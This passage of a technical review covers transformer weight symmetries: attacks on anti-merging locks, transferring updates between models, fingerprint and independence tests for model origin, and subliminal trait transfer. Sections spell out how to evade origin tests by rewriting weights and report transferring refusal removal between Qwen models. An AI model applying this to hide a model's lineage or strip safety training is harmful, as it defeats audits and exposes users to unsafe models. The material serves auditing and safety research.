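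Neither defence changes the coordinates of the residual stream, so steering vectors and sparse autoencoders that work on the original model's residual stream also work on the protected model's.

### Undoing a rewrite with the public ancestor

Someone who wants to merge a protected model usually has its ancestor. Fine-tuning changes each neuron far less than neurons differ from one another, so matching the protected model's neurons to the ancestor's should recover their original order. The scale factors are also easy to recover, since each is a single number that least squares can estimate.

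Wei and colleagues tested this attack on a model fine-tuned to read house numbers. Merged models reached 84.1% accuracy without the defence, 7.1% with it, and 80.3% once the attacker had matched the protected model to the ancestor. Wei and colleagues then strengthened the defence by setting a random 10% of the weights to zero. This reduced the merged model's accuracy after matching to 64.4%, but also lowered the protected model's own accuracy from 97.5% to 96.3%.

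An attacker could probably get around this stronger version by filling in the missing weights from the ancestor after matching, since the zeros show which ones are missing. That would discard a tenth of the fine-tuning changes, less than people often discard on purpose when merging with DARE.

MergeLock looks much stronger in the table, but the test was too narrow to show that it is. Wang and colleagues searched only for rotations, while MergeLock also stretches the coordinates of each head. A rotation preserves singular values, so it cannot undo stretching. They conclude that recovery is infeasible without data or a lot of computation, but the symmetry suggests a cheap attack that needs no data. For each head, find the matrix U that minimises

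‖W_Q(ancestor) − U W_Q(protected)‖².

This is ordinary least squares. Then multiply the protected queries by U and the keys by (Uᵀ)⁻¹.

For example, a head of size 1 might have query weights (2, 0) in the ancestor and (2.1, 0.1) after fine-tuning. If MergeLock multiplies them by 50, the released weights are (105, 5). The best U is 210/11,050, or about 0.019, which brings the weights back to about (2.00, 0.10). The key weights end up about 5% larger than before MergeLock's rewrite, which offsets the smaller query weights and keeps the attention scores exactly those of the fine-tuned model. Even an inaccurate U preserves the function, as long as it is invertible. The attack should therefore restore most of the merge, unless the random matrices are so extreme that rounding destroys information.

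An attacker could also avoid the search by merging the products W_QᵀW_K and W_O W_V, which MergeLock leaves unchanged. Maurya, Lin and colleagues (2026) merge attention heads this way in *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment*, then split each merged product back into two matrices. They developed their method, SLOA, for ordinary fine-tuned models, but the same algebra applies to locked ones. Llama 2's rotary position embeddings prevent this for queries and keys, so SLOA merges only the value-output products in that model. Rotary embeddings also weaken the lock, because they allow far fewer ways to rewrite the query and key matrices.

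Wei and colleagues also describe an attack that no function-preserving rewrite can stop. An attacker can have the protected model label new data, train a fresh copy of the ancestor on those labels and merge that copy. In their test, the merged model reached 82.3%. They consider the attack impractical because it needs suitable data and takes more resources than fine-tuning a new model.

### Training an update to fail when rescaled

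Rewrites also need access to all the weights, so developers who publish only a LoRA update can't use them. Jang, Kim and colleagues applied MergeLock to such updates in *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026). Even without a merge, average accuracy fell from 88.1% to about 6%, because the frozen ancestor's weights stayed in their old coordinates.

Their own method, TRAP², builds the protection into fine-tuning. Merging usually multiplies each task vector τ by some number s other than 1, so TRAP² trains τ to work only at full strength. With t₀ for the ancestor's weights, it minimises

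L(t₀ + τ) − c × the average of L(t₀ + sτ)/s,

where s varies over a range that excludes values near 1, and c sets the strength of the protection. The first term keeps the loss low for the model as released, while the second raises it at other strengths.

On CLIP, the protected updates averaged 88.1% accuracy when used alone, the same as ordinary ones. Jang and colleagues then merged one protected update with seven ordinary ones. Under task arithmetic, average accuracy was 23.1%, compared with 48.3% when none was protected and 42.5% for CLIP without fine-tuning. Training the merged model further on task data raised average accuracy to 45.5% with protection and 56.9% without it.

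Matching cannot undo this defence, because the neurons are already in the right order. The failure is a property of the learned function itself near t₀ + τ.

TRAP² would be risky as a way to protect safety tuning. If L measures the loss on examples of correct refusals, the second term rewards wrong answers at every update strength except the intended one. Anyone who halved the update might then get a model that readily complies with harmful requests. A bad merge of a locked model instead scrambles its attention layers, which should damage its abilities along with its refusals. Published accuracy scores for these defences don't show how a failed merge responds to harmful requests.

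### An exact transfer

People can also move an update to another model instead of merging whole models. Suppose a developer has safety-tuned a checkpoint with weights t, giving t + u, and wants to apply the same update u to a rewritten copy gt. Reordering, rotation, rescaling and the maps inside heads are all linear once g is fixed, so

g(t + u) = g(t) + g(u).

Adding g(u) to the copy therefore gives an exact equivalent of the safety-tuned model. It refuses the same requests and makes the same mistakes.

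Adding u itself can do the opposite of what the developer wants. In the two-neuron network introduced earlier, suppose the update changes the outgoing weights from (1, −1) to (1.5, −1.5), which raises the output from x to 1.5x. The swapped copy has outgoing weights (−1, 1). Adding the original update, (0.5, −0.5), changes them to (−0.5, 0.5) and lowers the output to 0.5x. Adding the swapped update, (−0.5, 0.5), changes them to (−1.5, 1.5) and gives the correct output of 1.5x.

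Moving the normalisation gains into neighbouring matrices multiplies weights together, so this step is nonlinear. Developers should apply it to both t and t + u before subtracting one from the other.

### Transfer between separately pretrained models

For a model B from another pretraining run, no known symmetry turns A's weights into B's. Let r be what remains after the best match, so that B = gA + r. For a task vector τ learned on A,

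B + gτ = g(A + τ) + r.

If r is zero, the transfer is exact. In practice r is large, because separately trained networks stay far apart even after matching. The update then works only if B responds to it as A does, and only an experiment can show whether it does.

Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, tested this with a method called TransFusion. It computes

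B + απ(τ),

where π is a reordering found from the two pretrained models' weights alone and α sets the strength. To find π, TransFusion first pairs the attention heads by comparing the singular values of their query, key and value matrices, which don't depend on the order of coordinates inside a head. It then reorders the coordinates within each pair and matches the feed-forward neurons as usual. The same π works for every later task vector from A.

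They used two CLIP models with the same architecture but different pretraining data, and set α to 1. The table gives B's accuracy in percent on satellite images (EuroSAT), house numbers (SVHN), traffic signs (GTSRB) and textures (DTD).

| Weights | EuroSAT | SVHN | GTSRB | DTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | 49.0 | 46.0 | 43.4 | 47.5 |
| B + τ, not matched | 41.4 | 24.0 | 38.0 | 47.4 |
| B + π(τ), Git Re-Basin | 50.0 | 46.8 | 44.2 | 46.6 |
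| B + π(τ), TransFusion | 54.0 | 49.6 | 44.5 | 47.7 |

Matching matters, since the unmatched update did serious damage. But the gains are small, considering that fine-tuning brought A above 95% on every task except textures, where it reached 75%. TransFusion lowered B's accuracy on a general set of images by at most half a point. On four language tasks, it raised the accuracy of CLIP's text encoder by 2.5 to 6.5 points.

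The symmetries of transformers may explain why so little transferred. TransFusion only reorders coordinates, while the residual streams of separately trained transformers seem to differ by a rotation. TransFusion also orders coordinates differently in different layers. It corrects the mismatch by adding a reordering to each skip connection, where a layer's input joins its output, but Model B has no such reorderings.

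### Filtering an update with the new model's gradients

*Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (Rinaldi, Panariello et al., 2025) introduces GradFix, which uses a few labelled examples instead of matching. GradFix computes the gradient of B's loss on each example and finds the majority sign for each weight. It then keeps an entry of τ only if it would move the weight in the direction that lowers B's loss, and sets the rest to zero.

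If gᵢ is the true gradient for weight i, each kept entry changes the loss by about −α|gᵢ||τᵢ|, so a small enough step cannot raise the loss. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it would also hold for a random vector filtered the same way.

The experiments used another pair of CLIP models and five tasks. B scored 54.4% on average before the transfer and 94.7% after full fine-tuning. With one labelled example per class, GradFix reached 64.5%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples reached 59.9%. TransFusion reached only 55.7% on this pair, so its modest gains may not carry over to other models.

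It is unclear how much GradFix transfers, because giving every entry of τ the sign that B's gradients favoured, whatever its original sign, produced 64.2%, almost the same as filtering. The direction of the update thus comes almost entirely from B's labelled examples, and the old task vector mainly sets how far each weight moves. For a safety update, those examples would have to show correct refusals, and the result would probably depend heavily on which ones the developer chose.

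### Rotating updates and copying their effects

THESEUS, from Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, allows rotations and also works between models of different widths. It runs both pretrained models on the same inputs. For each weight matrix, it fits one orthogonal map Q_in from A's input activations to B's and another, Q_out, between their output activations, using the Procrustes method. The transferred update is

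τ_B = Q_out τ_A Q_inᵀ.

The matrix Q_inᵀ converts B's input to A's coordinates, τ_A computes the change there, and Q_out converts the result to B's coordinates. If the models' widths differ, Q_in and Q_out are rectangular. If B were an exact rotated copy of A, and the inputs varied in enough directions, this would transfer the update exactly.

Rinaldi and colleagues used the CLIP pair from the GradFix tests, this time on eight tasks. B scored 60.3% before the transfer and 92.3% after full fine-tuning. With one example per class, it reached 71.4% with THESEUS and 71.2% with GradFix, compared with 61.5% for TransFusion. With 20 examples per class, THESEUS reached 75.5%. THESEUS fits its maps without labels, but the researchers used labelled data to choose α for the reported scores.

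THESEUS raised average accuracy from 58.8% to as much as 69.5% when transferring updates to a wider CLIP model. Random updates sent through the fitted maps raised it by less than half a point, so the gain depends on the content of the update. This is better evidence of real transfer than GradFix has.

When the models also differ in depth, B has no counterpart for some of A's layers. ARIADNE, from Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Rebasin to Functional Transfer Across Heterogeneous Transformers*, therefore copies the effect of fine-tuning instead of the weight changes:

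1. Pair each layer of B with the layer of A at about the same relative depth.
2. Run a set of inputs through A before and after fine-tuning, and record how the residual stream changes at each paired layer.
3. Rotate these changes into B's coordinates, using a Procrustes map fitted to the two pretrained models.
4. Use regression to change the last feed-forward matrix of each layer in B so that it adds the desired change.

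Rotating A's residual stream doesn't affect the result, because the fitted map cancels the rotation. Moving updates from a 12-layer CLIP model to a 24-layer one with ARIADNE raised average accuracy from 73.9% to 84.5%, while THESEUS reached 75.6%. Moving instruction tuning from Qwen2.5-0.5B to the 1.5B model raised the larger model's instruction-following score from 25.4% to 43.5%. Transferring mathematical skill in either direction produced gains of only about one point.

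### Merging separately pretrained transformers

A full merge is harder than transferring an update because it also averages the two pretrained models, rather than keeping B's pretrained weights. The residue r then affects everything the model does. Even learned matching doesn't solve this for language models, since loss barriers remain between small GPT-2 models after matching.

Most methods that merge transformers without training avoid the problem of different coordinates by merging models that share an ancestor. SLOA, one such method, merges models one part at a time, using a few hundred inputs per task to make each merged part reproduce the outputs of the originals. It fits each part using the activations it will receive from the parts already merged, so later layers can correct earlier errors. For 20 CLIP models, SLOA reached 80.1% on average, compared with 61.1% for plain averaging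 and 74.5% for the best competing method.

Maurya and colleagues found that this correction accounts for most of the improvement, while merging the products inside attention heads adds a smaller gain. The smaller gain fits the theory, since models with a shared ancestor already have nearly the same coordinates in each head. The products would matter more for separately pretrained models, but they depend on the residual stream's coordinates, so someone would still have to match those first.

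A more practical option is to merge only the updates. In the GradFix experiments, Rinaldi and colleagues fine-tuned five separately pretrained CLIP models on the same task and moved all five updates to a sixth. Adding the raw updates lowered the sixth model's average accuracy from 54.4% to 39.6%, while filtering each update before combining them raised it to 67.4%. The result is still the sixth model with a better update, and it doesn't combine what the other five learned in pretraining.

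### Moving refusals to another model

If safety updates transferred well, a developer could tune one model and apply the update to its successors. None of these papers reports transferring a safety update and then measuring refusals, excessive refusals and capability. The closest test, in the ARIADNE paper, transferred a change that removes refusals.

Rinaldi and colleagues started with instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models and versions edited to stop refusing. They measured how often each model failed to refuse harmful requests from HarmBench, and measured capability on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

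| Transfer | Target's non-refusals before | After | Target's ARC score before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B to 1.5B | 27.9% | 67.9% | 38.7% | 35.9% |
| 1.5B to 0.5B | 54.2% | 67.5% | 28.6% | 27.3% |

THESEUS left both models' refusals almost unchanged. The ARIADNE result is a warning for developers, because someone who removes refusals from a small model can apparently transfer much of the effect to a larger one. But a model that stops refusing may still not give useful help with a harmful request. The small losses on ARC also suggest that general damage may have caused part of the change. Testing a random update of the same size would have helped to rule that out.

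Success at removing refusals doesn't show that they can be added. An update that removes refusals only has to suppress one kind of response, while one that adds them has to make the model recognise harmful requests and still answer similar harmless ones. A crude update that made B refuse everything would get a perfect score on HarmBench.

A direct test could use two separately pretrained language models, A and B, that follow instructions but rarely refuse:

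1. Safety-tune A on harmful requests and on harmless ones that look alarming, and check that the tuning works on A.
2. Move the update to an exact rewritten copy of A. The copy should behave just like the tuned A, apart from rounding, so any other result points to a mistake in the code.
3. Move the update to B without matching, with a reordering, with rotations and with ARIADNE.
4. For comparison, add random updates of the same size to B, fine-tune B on the few examples that the transfer used, and give another copy of B the full safety tuning.
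5. Choose α on one set of prompts. On new prompts, measure harmful responses, refusals of harmless requests and capability.

As with activation matching, the inputs used to fit the maps should include harmful requests. The new prompts should include other languages and jailbreaks, because an update could transfer refusals of familiar phrases without transferring the ability to recognise harm.

The most informative test compares the transferred update with direct fine-tuning on the same few examples. If both versions of B refuse the same number of harmless requests but the one with the transferred update gives fewer harmful responses, then A's safety tuning contributed something that the examples alone did not. If the two perform alike, the developer may as well fine-tune B directly.

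## Testing for shared origin, and why origin matters for inherited traits

Model cards don't always name the checkpoint a developer started from, and some developers have passed off a fine-tuned copy of a public model as their own work. An auditor therefore has to compare the models themselves, but comparing raw weights isn't enough because the rewrites that block merging also hide a model's origin. The auditor needs either a quantity that these rewrites can't change or a way to undo them.

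### A quantity that survives rewriting

Methods that match attention heads use the product M = W_QᵀW_K because any permitted change of coordinates U inside a head cancels in it, with or without rotary positions. Rotating the residual stream by an orthogonal matrix S does change the product, to

(W_QSᵀ)ᵀ(W_KSᵀ) = S W_QᵀW_K Sᵀ = S M Sᵀ.

But S does not change the singular values. If M = XΣYᵀ, then SMSᵀ = (SX)Σ(SY)ᵀ. The columns of SX and SY are still perpendicular and of length 1, so the singular values of SMSᵀ are also those in Σ.

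For example, suppose an attention head of size 1 reads from a residual stream of width 2 and has W_Q = (2, 0) and W_K = (0, 3). The only nonzero entry of M is 6, so its singular values are 6 and 0. Now suppose we multiply the query weights by 5, divide the key weights by 5, and rotate the residual stream by 90 degrees. The weights become (0, 10) and (−0.6, 0). The only nonzero entry of the new product is −6, so the singular values are still 6 and 0.

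Adding up M over all the heads of a layer also removes the effect of reordering the heads.

Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, build a fingerprint from these singular values and the eigenvalues of W_QW_Kᵀ. Rewriting turns W_QW_Kᵀ into U(W_QW_Kᵀ)U⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues. They also explain that the singular values should survive light fine-tuning, because if training changes M by ΔM, no singular value can move by more than the largest singular value of ΔM.

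Someone could still evade the test by changing the normalisation gains. Doubling one gain and halving the matching column of W_Q, W_K and W_V preserves the outputs but changes M. In the example, doubling the first gain turns W_Q into (1, 0), and the singular value falls from 6 to 3. An auditor can prevent this by multiplying the gains into the matrices before computing M.

Matching singular values don't prove that two models share an origin. Ito and colleagues found almost the same singular values in the hidden layers of separately trained image networks. If attention products behave similarly, two training runs with the same recipe but different random seeds could have matching fingerprints without sharing any weights.

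### How often fingerprints fail

*Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents GhostSpec, which compares two models by the singular values of W_QᵀW_K and W_OW_V in every layer. If the models differ in depth, GhostSpec pairs up their layers. It converts the average difference into a score that is higher for more similar models. The table compares it with PCS, an older method that takes the cosine similarity of the raw weights.

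| Model compared with Llama-2-7B | GhostSpec | PCS |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B (fine-tuned) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Llemma-7B (heavily fine-tuned) | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Reordered copy | 0.98 | 0.39 |
| 70% of weights removed, then retrained | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Sheared-Llama 1.3B (whole parts removed) | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| Merged model | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (unrelated) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| OPT-6.7B (unrelated) | 0.50 | 0.00 |

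GhostSpec had an F1 score of 0.987 on 55 pairs of models, which corresponds to one mistake. But Wang and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on those same pairs, and only 17 or 18 of the pairs could have been unrelated. A method that wrongly flagged 15% of unrelated pairs would still classify 17 out of 17 correctly about 6% of the time. The unrelated models they name also come from different developers who used different training recipes, so they don't settle the question about random seeds.

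Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, ran a larger comparison with a fixed threshold of 0.5. They compared 56 models from seven families, including fine-tuned, merged, compressed and distilled versions, with 14 source models. This gave 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs, or slightly fewer for PCS, which cannot handle some compressed models.

| Method | What it compares | Related pairs missed | Unrelated pairs flagged |
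|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | Raw weights | 8.3% | 0% |
| ICS | Weight products that reordering can't change | 6.1% | 0% |
| REEF | Activations | 0% | 100% |
| CREF | Activations along chosen concepts | 0% | 97.9% |
| AttnDiff | Changes in attention patterns | 0% | 71.4% |
| TrFP | Size of each layer's update | 0% | 0% |

The weight-based methods gave no false alarms but missed some related models. In a separate test on pruned versions of Llama-2-7B, PCS scores showed almost no similarity and ICS stayed below 0.58. TrFP, the method that Tang, Wu and colleagues propose, runs 200 prompts through a model and records only how far each layer moves the residual stream, a distance that rotations can't change. The comparison did not include GhostSpec or SELF.

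REEF's similarity measure, CKA, also ignores rotations, but it flagged every unrelated pair as related, so invariance alone is not enough to test for shared origin. The false matches are partly due to a statistical bias. With 200 inputs and 8,192 dimensions, two sets of random numbers score 0.976. Correcting the bias lowers this to 0.001, but unrelated language models still score between 0.61 and 0.80, apparently because models trained on similar text come to represent it in similar ways, whatever their origin.

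Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *FNF*, accept this kind of similarity as evidence of a common origin. They look for groups of neurons that are active together, compare the groups' activity across models, and count the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen as related. Such similarity may help identify a model's family, but it doesn't show that one model inherited another's weights.

### Testing a match against chance

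All these scores need a threshold, but there is no obvious way to derive one because nobody knows in advance how similar two unrelated models should be. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, avoid this problem by using permutation symmetry. The random starting weights determine the order of the neurons in a layer. If two models started separately, neuron 1 of one model is no more likely to resemble neuron 1 of the other than neuron 500, but a fine-tuned model keeps its ancestor's order.

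Their test has four steps:

1. Pair the neurons of a feed-forward layer in the two models by the cosine similarity of their incoming weights, using an assignment algorithm.
2. Compute the rank correlation between each neuron's number and its partner's number. It is 1 if every neuron's partner has the same number.
3. Find the p-value, which is the probability that a random pairing would give a correlation at least this high.
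4. Combine the p-values from all layers.

The p-value is valid if both models have the same architecture and at least one of them was initialized and trained in a way that treats all neurons in a layer alike. SGD and Adam satisfy the training condition, but a rule that set each neuron's learning rate by its index would not. Developers who know how they trained their own model can therefore rely on a tiny p-value without trusting the other developer.

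A large p-value is much weaker evidence. Anyone who fine-tunes a model and then shuffles its neurons can make it look independent.

Zhu and colleagues tested 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture, which form 69 related and 141 unrelated pairs. For every related pair, the p-value was too small for standard computer arithmetic, below about 10^−308. This held for Llemma, whose further training used more than a third as much text as Llama 2's pretraining. They also trained two OLMo models on the same data from different random initializations. The p-values from this test and a version based on activations ranged from 0.12 to 0.82, so the shared training recipe did not produce a false positive.

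### A version for disguised models

Any reordering of the neurons in a gated feed-forward layer must move each neuron's two rows of incoming weights, g and u, together. Zhu and colleagues use this to test reordered models. They run both models on the same text, pair neurons across the models once by the values of g·x and once by u·x, and measure how well the two pairings agree. If one model is a shuffled copy of the other, both pairings recover the same shuffle.

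This version has no exact p-value, because separately trained models can contain neurons with similar functions, and the two pairings might agree on those neurons without any common origin. In practice the results behaved like p-values, spread almost evenly between 0 and 1 for the 141 unrelated pairs and practically zero for all the related ones. The test still worked when Zhu and colleagues replaced a layer of Vicuna with one twice as wide, trained from scratch to imitate the original. It also identified the layers Meta had probably kept from Llama 3.1 8B when it made the smaller Llama 3.2 models.

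The published matching step appears to leave an easy attack open. Flipping the signs of u and the outgoing weights, which is a symmetry of gated neurons, turns a cosine similarity of 1 into −1. If someone did this to every neuron, the pairing by u·x would miss the true partners while the pairing by g·x still found them, so the two pairings would disagree and the copy would look independent. Retraining a layer is unlikely to reveal this weakness, because a retrained neuron should end up with either sign about equally often, and half the true pairs are more than enough for the test. Using the absolute value of the cosine should close the gap.

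A tiny p-value for two models may mean that one descends from the other or that both descend from a third, and none of these tests can distinguish the two cases. Zhu and colleagues define independence by the random starting weights alone, so a model trained from scratch on another model's outputs counts as independent of it.

### Evidence from outputs alone

Rewriting a model's weights using a symmetry doesn't change its outputs, so comparing outputs avoids the problem of symmetries. It also works without access to the weights, but outputs reflect training data as well as ancestry.

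In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) give models 250 fixed prompts and record each model's 20 most likely next tokens for each prompt. To compare two models, they divide the number of tokens shared by both lists by the number of distinct tokens across the two lists, then average the result over all prompts. They calculate the main scores from a layer close to the output.

GPT-2-XL and OPT-6.7B, which different companies trained separately, scored 0.40. Three models fine-tuned from a documented base averaged 0.39 with that base (individually 0.57, 0.31 and 0.29). Pairs with no documented relationship averaged 0.22. Pythia models of different sizes, which share training data but no weights, had the highest average, 0.48. GPT-2 and OPT also have overlapping sources of training text, which probably explains their score.

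The method is better at narrowing the list of possible base models than at identifying the true one. Among 33 candidates, it ranked the true base first for one of the five models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the outputs of its R1 model, and second for the other four. Wu and colleagues warn against treating the score alone as proof of a model's history.

Zhu and colleagues found the same weakness when they compared next-token probabilities directly. CodeLlama descends from Llama 2, while Meta trained the original LLaMA separately. Yet the original LLaMA's predictions were closer to Llama 2's than CodeLlama's were.

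### A fingerprint made from refusals

In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, Xu and Sheng (2026) base their fingerprint on safety training. For each layer, they subtract a model's average activation on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones and scale the result to length 1 to get a refusal direction. They then average these directions over the middle layers and compare models by the cosine similarity of their averages.

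Among 76 derived models, the fingerprint picked the right family out of six every time. Similarity to the original depended on the kind of change:

| Change to the model | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|
| Rounding the weights | 0.97–0.99 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.80–0.96 |
| Other fine-tuning | 0.68–0.93 |
| Merging | 0.67–0.79 |
| Breaking the safety training (two models) | About 0.5 |
| None (unrelated models) | Below 0.1 |

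Xu and Sheng suggest that the drop to 0.5 could serve as a sign of tampering, but other changes also lower the score. A pruned Llama model scored only about 0.3 against its fine-tuned and merged relatives, and a distilled one scored between 0.5 and 0.65. A low score is therefore a reason to test a model's refusals, but not proof that someone has removed them.

Rotating the residual stream rotates the fingerprint, just as it rotates a steering vector. In a stream of width 4,096, the cosine between the refusal directions before and after a random rotation is typically only about 0.016, so an equivalent copy of the model would look unrelated. For the same reason, the near-zero scores between model families don't show that the families refuse in different ways.

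A possible fix is to compare the refusal directions of different layers within each model. Rotation does not change the cosine between a model's directions at layers 10 and 20, for instance. Tests would need to show whether these cosines differ enough between model families to identify a model's family.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also inherit a trait without inheriting any weights. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model through data that seem unrelated to it. In the standard experiment, researchers give one copy of a model a preference, such as a love of owls, and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that isn't a plain list and fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. The fresh copy then names owls as its favourite animal more often.

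Cloud and colleagues also proved that, under suitable conditions, if a student and teacher start with the same weights, training the student on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in a direction that agrees with the change in the teacher's weights.

The core of the argument is short if the steps are small and the loss is the squared error. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and θ₀ + εΔ the teacher's weights, where ε is small. For some input, let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights at θ₀. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about εJΔ. One step of gradient descent on half the squared difference, with learning rate η, moves the student by

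ηε JᵀJΔ.

The dot product of this step with the teacher's change is

ηε ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = ηε‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. If the teacher acquired its trait through a gradient step on some loss, the same expression is roughly the amount by which the student's loss on the trait falls. Nothing in the argument requires the input to concern the trait. Lists of numbers will do, as long as the teacher's change affects its output on them.

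If the student starts from different weights, its step depends on its own derivatives and on every other difference between the two models, so the dot product can have either sign. The theorem doesn't guarantee transfer in that case, but it doesn't rule it out.

### Why weight distance is the wrong test

Reordering the teacher's neurons and rotating its residual stream leaves its next-token probabilities unchanged, apart from rounding. With the same random draws, the rewritten teacher therefore produces the same lists, and a student trained on them ends up with the same weights and the same preference for owls as a student of the original teacher.

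In the two-neuron network introduced at the start, let the student be A, which returns x, and let the teacher have outgoing weights of (1.5, −1.5), so that it returns 1.5x. The distance between their weights is about 0.7. Swapping the teacher's neurons raises the distance to about 4.5, but the teacher still returns 1.5x, and the student still learns to match it.

An auditor who cleared the swapped teacher because its weights are far from the student's would miss the risk. It is better to use the invariants and the robust matching test to check whether any symmetry brings the two sets of weights close together. Rewriting the student can matter more than rewriting the teacher, because Adam treats rotated copies differently, but a reordered student still learns the same thing.

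### Transfer without a shared start

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo reported transfer between models that share no starting weights, training data or architecture. They used small language models, mainly the 160-million-parameter Pythia, and trained many students with different settings. Control students learned from the number lists of a model without the animal preference. The table shows the share of students that gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the median gain among those students.

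| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

In every row, far more students beat the controls than chance would explain. Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared start, but a shared start makes it much stronger. Among Pythia models, the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. In OLMo, transfer occurred with hardly any such damage.

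The experiment also shows that people can easily be wrong about a model's origin. Some public Pythia variants that were supposed to have different starting weights turned out to share them, so Tang and colleagues had to train new ones.

They also tested a method closer to commercial practice, in which the student writes ordinary text and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of the 30, the student learned more from the other model in the pair than from a teacher based on its own starting checkpoint. But this transfer may not be very subliminal, because although the text mentioned no animals, the teacher's probabilities still covered words such as "bear". In a variant that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, removing animal names from the loss eliminated almost all transfer from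 the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter one.

In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) argue that a trait transfers only when teacher and student start from the same weights. On their account, a preference for owls changes the numbers a model generates through accidental connections in its weights, and only a student with the same connections can pick up the preference from those numbers. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama.

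This is good evidence that accidental structure can carry a trait. It doesn't show that only accidental structure can, because the teacher and student always had the same weights, including the noise. The October results contradict the strict requirement but fit a weaker version, in which most of the signal depends on shared accidental structure and a smaller part does not.

The smaller part might come from associations between numbers and animals that many models learn from ordinary text. Tang, Anand and Paulo found that the frequencies of the teacher's numbers, without their order or context, accounted for 40% to 92% of the transfer between copies of the same Pythia model, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Frequencies are simple enough that a different model could plausibly learn from them, but this explanation is a guess. All the October experiments tested harmless preferences, mostly for animals,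 so they don't show how readily a dangerous trait would pass between unrelated models.

### What a shared origin is evidence for

When researchers find a hidden trigger or a reliable jailbreak in one checkpoint, it makes sense to check its descendants and siblings next. Fine-tuning often changes the weights only slightly, so a flaw in the ancestor may well survive. An origin test can identify these related models even when their developers have not disclosed which model they started from.

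A test for shared origin can't show that a related model is as safe as the original. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, training on ten harmful examples removed most of LLaMA2-7B-chat's refusals. Training on so few examples would barely change the weights, so any good origin test would still link the damaged model to the original.

A model with a separate origin can still share another model's traits, because it may have learned from similar data or from the other model's outputs. Zhu and colleagues' tests classify a student with its own random initialization as independent of its teacher. Developers should record both the checkpoint they started from and the models that generated their training data. They should test the student for each teacher's known flaws, starting with teachers that share an ancestor with it.
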